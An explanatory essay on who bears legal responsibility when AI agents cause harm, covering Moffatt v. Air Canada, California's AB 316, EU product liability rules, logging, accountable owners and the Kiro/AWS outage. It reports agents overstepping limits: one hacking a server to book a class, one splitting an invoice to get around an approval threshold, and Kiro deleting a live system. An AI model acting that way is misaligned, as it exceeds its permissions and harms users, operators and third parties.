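When an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, even if that person barely controlled it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they can absorb the blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In the invoice case this would be the clerk, especially if the agent used the clerk's access token and the bank's log reads "The clerk paid 9,800".

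Contracts can have a similar effect on compensation. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a major AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term may settle whether the provider or the customer pays, but it is not evidence of who could have prevented the mistake.

### "The AI did it" as a defence

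The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". That description of the argument is the tribunal's, though news reports often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to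 pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as Assembly Bill 316, has ruled out a similar defence since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), notes that no defendant was known to have succeeded with this argument.

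Its effect is limited. Plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others share the fault. California has rejected Matthias's conclusion as a defence, so the developer of the class-booking agent could not say "the agent did it by itself". But it could still argue for one of his premises, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the break-in.

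### Whose action is it?

On 4 August 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled on who had "accessed" a website when an agent visited it. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out and sued under laws against unauthorised computer access.

According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the court examined how the software worked. The agent runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that, on the evidence so far, the user was accessing Amazon with Perplexity's help. It cancelled an order that would have kept the agent off Amazon's site while the case continued.

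Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) quotes the court as calling the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". The ruling still allowed for claims under contract and other areas of law, and the result might differ for an agent that connects to a website from its provider's servers. The ruling also didn't decide who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing. But if other courts attribute an agent's actions to its user, they could reinforce the tendency to blame the nearest person.

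That case involved users who had asked for help with shopping. The law is less settled when nobody wanted the action. The main US computer-crime statute requires intent, and The Indian Express reports that no court has decided how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion. Civil claims over such break-ins will therefore probably depend on negligence. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI, so that attack may not lead to a ruling between the two companies.

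The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In October 2026, two US senators announced a bill that would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when those agents hack something. The bill had not become law when the firm wrote on 9 November.

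Older rules already cover many ordinary actions by agents. In nearly every US state, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind a company even if no person reviewed it. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will also draw on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under that law's rule of ratification, someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may count as having authorised it. If the finance director learned of the split, was glad to have avoided the late charge and did nothing, the company might later struggle to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

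### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products, including software, that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

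A court judging this must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. A manufacturer can't escape liability just by pleading that its product learned to do something new, as the maker of Matthias's lift could. It can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is probably the closest thing in the directive to a responsibility gap.

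The directive also lets an injured person claim the whole amount from any one of several companies liable for the same damage, and that company can then pursue the others. A contract can't limit what a company owes to the injured person. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then sells it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer too.

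But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work

A home assistant that deleted someone's family photos could fall under these rules. The overpaid invoice does not, because a company lost the money. The hacked server is also a poor fit, because leaking data neither destroys nor corrupts it. The people affected would probably have to rely on data protection law unless they suffered some other listed harm.

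### How a poor log can lose a case

A claimant normally has to prove their case. Missing records can make this easier for them in at least three ways.

A court may infer that evidence a party fails to produce would have hurt that party's case. In the Air Canada case, the airline was best able to show what the bereavement fare would have been, but it supplied no figure. The Civil Resolution Tribunal inferred that the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of about 380 dollars per flight. The airline also lost its contractual defence because it described the contract without providing the relevant part.

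The European Union's directive requires courts to draw a similar inference. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter for an agent log of several million tokens. If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume the product was defective.

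The third way applies when a case is so complex that, even after disclosure, the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its link to the damage. The court must then presume the disputed point if the claimant shows that it is at least likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would need evidence, which for an agent usually means a log.

A company might think it safer to keep no log. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company that never recorded its agent's actions may not trigger the presumption that applies when evidence is withheld. A log that records the agent's reasoning can also hurt the company's defence. In the class-booking example, that reasoning is the best evidence that the agent recognised the danger and went ahead anyway.

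Still, keeping no log is risky for the company. The missing log may help the claimant show excessive difficulty, and it leaves the company unable to prove that someone else was at fault. If the clerk had ordered the split, for example, the clerk's message would be the company's best evidence. The EU AI Act will require logs only for high-risk systems.

### Naming an owner

Courts usually don't decide who pays until long after the event, but a company can name an owner for each agent or workflow in advance and make that owner responsible for explaining the agent's actions.

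IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests how to divide this work. Senior leaders set the permitted uses and limits. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent, security teams protect it, and users follow the rules and report problems. In one example, from PwC Singapore, agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure that people oversee the system. Other staff assess the risks, maintain the agents and check the drafts.

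Having one owner among many contributors is useful because an auditor knows whom to ask. It doesn't mean that the owner is to blame for everything. Assuming the finance director owns the invoice workflow, the likely answers for the three cases are:

| Action | Who is to blame | Who bears the loss | Who has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk orders the split | The clerk | The company, unless the supplier repays the overcharge | The finance director, with the clerk's message as evidence |
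| The clerk asks for payment today and the agent splits the bill | Probably whoever wrote the limit without considering a split | The company, as above | The finance director |
| The assistant agent hacks a server to book a class | Possibly nobody, unless the developer ignored warnings | Unsettled, though the developer is an obvious target for a claim | The developer, since the user could not have known |

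IMDA also suggests requiring approval for irreversible actions such as payments, and refusing an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. Refusing by default would have stopped the split only if the approval limit applied to the whole invoice.

Approval can also become a formality. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. An approver who accepts 400 payments in a row, at four seconds each, may not be reading them. The payments may also all be correct, so a company could include a few invoices with deliberate errors to test whether the approver catches them.

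The owner needs enough time to review the agent's actions. If an agent makes 200 payments a day and each takes two minutes to review, checking them all would take almost seven hours, and an owner who is supposed to do that will probably review very few of them. If the owner reviews only invoices over 10,000 euros and there are five a day, the work takes ten minutes.

The owner, in this case the finance director, also needs to be able to read the log, including the amounts and invoice totals, to change the limit, and to suspend the agent's access to the bank. Without these powers, the director is accountable in name only and becomes another crumple zone, blamed for actions they couldn't control. Article 26 of the AI Act similarly requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

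Some of these powers may depend on the agent's supplier. IMDA advises companies to ask the supplier for logs of tool calls and access history. If the supplier can't provide them, IMDA advises companies to consider restricting the agent's task or choosing another product.

### The dispute over Kiro

In December 2025, a 13-hour outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Engineers had let Kiro make changes without oversight, and it decided to delete and recreate the system it was working on. Kiro reportedly had an operator's permissions, and nobody else had to review its changes.

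Amazon disputed this account. It called the cause "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It added that the disruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and had led to no customer inquiries. By then it had added safeguards in response to the outage, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

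Much of this disagreement comes from assuming that the cause must be either the person or the AI. On the reported facts, both pass the but-for test described earlier. With narrower permissions, Kiro could not have deleted the system, and if Kiro had chosen a different fix, the broad permissions would have done no harm that day. Amazon is right that any tool can misuse excessive permissions, but most tools do not decide for themselves to delete a system. The risk that an agent will do so is a reason to give it fewer permissions.

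"User error" also does not specify which user made the error. It might have been the engineer who ran Kiro, the person who configured the access role, or whoever allowed changes to live systems without a second reviewer. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a target of 80% weekly use and were closely tracking adoption. If so, some responsibility may lie with people who never touched the system. Amazon has not published a log that would let outsiders check, so the engineer's share of the blame is unclear.

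In March 2026, Amazon described an incident on its shopping site that raised a similar question. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error and said the cause was unrelated to AI, though it accepted that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The statement does not mention who was responsible for keeping the wiki up to date.

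A named owner would help in the Kiro case only if Amazon chose the right person. The engineer who ran Kiro could presumably have stopped it, given enough warning, but may not have been able to narrow the access role or require a second reviewer. Amazon responded by changing the rules for access to live systems, so the person with authority over those rules would have been a better owner than the engineer.
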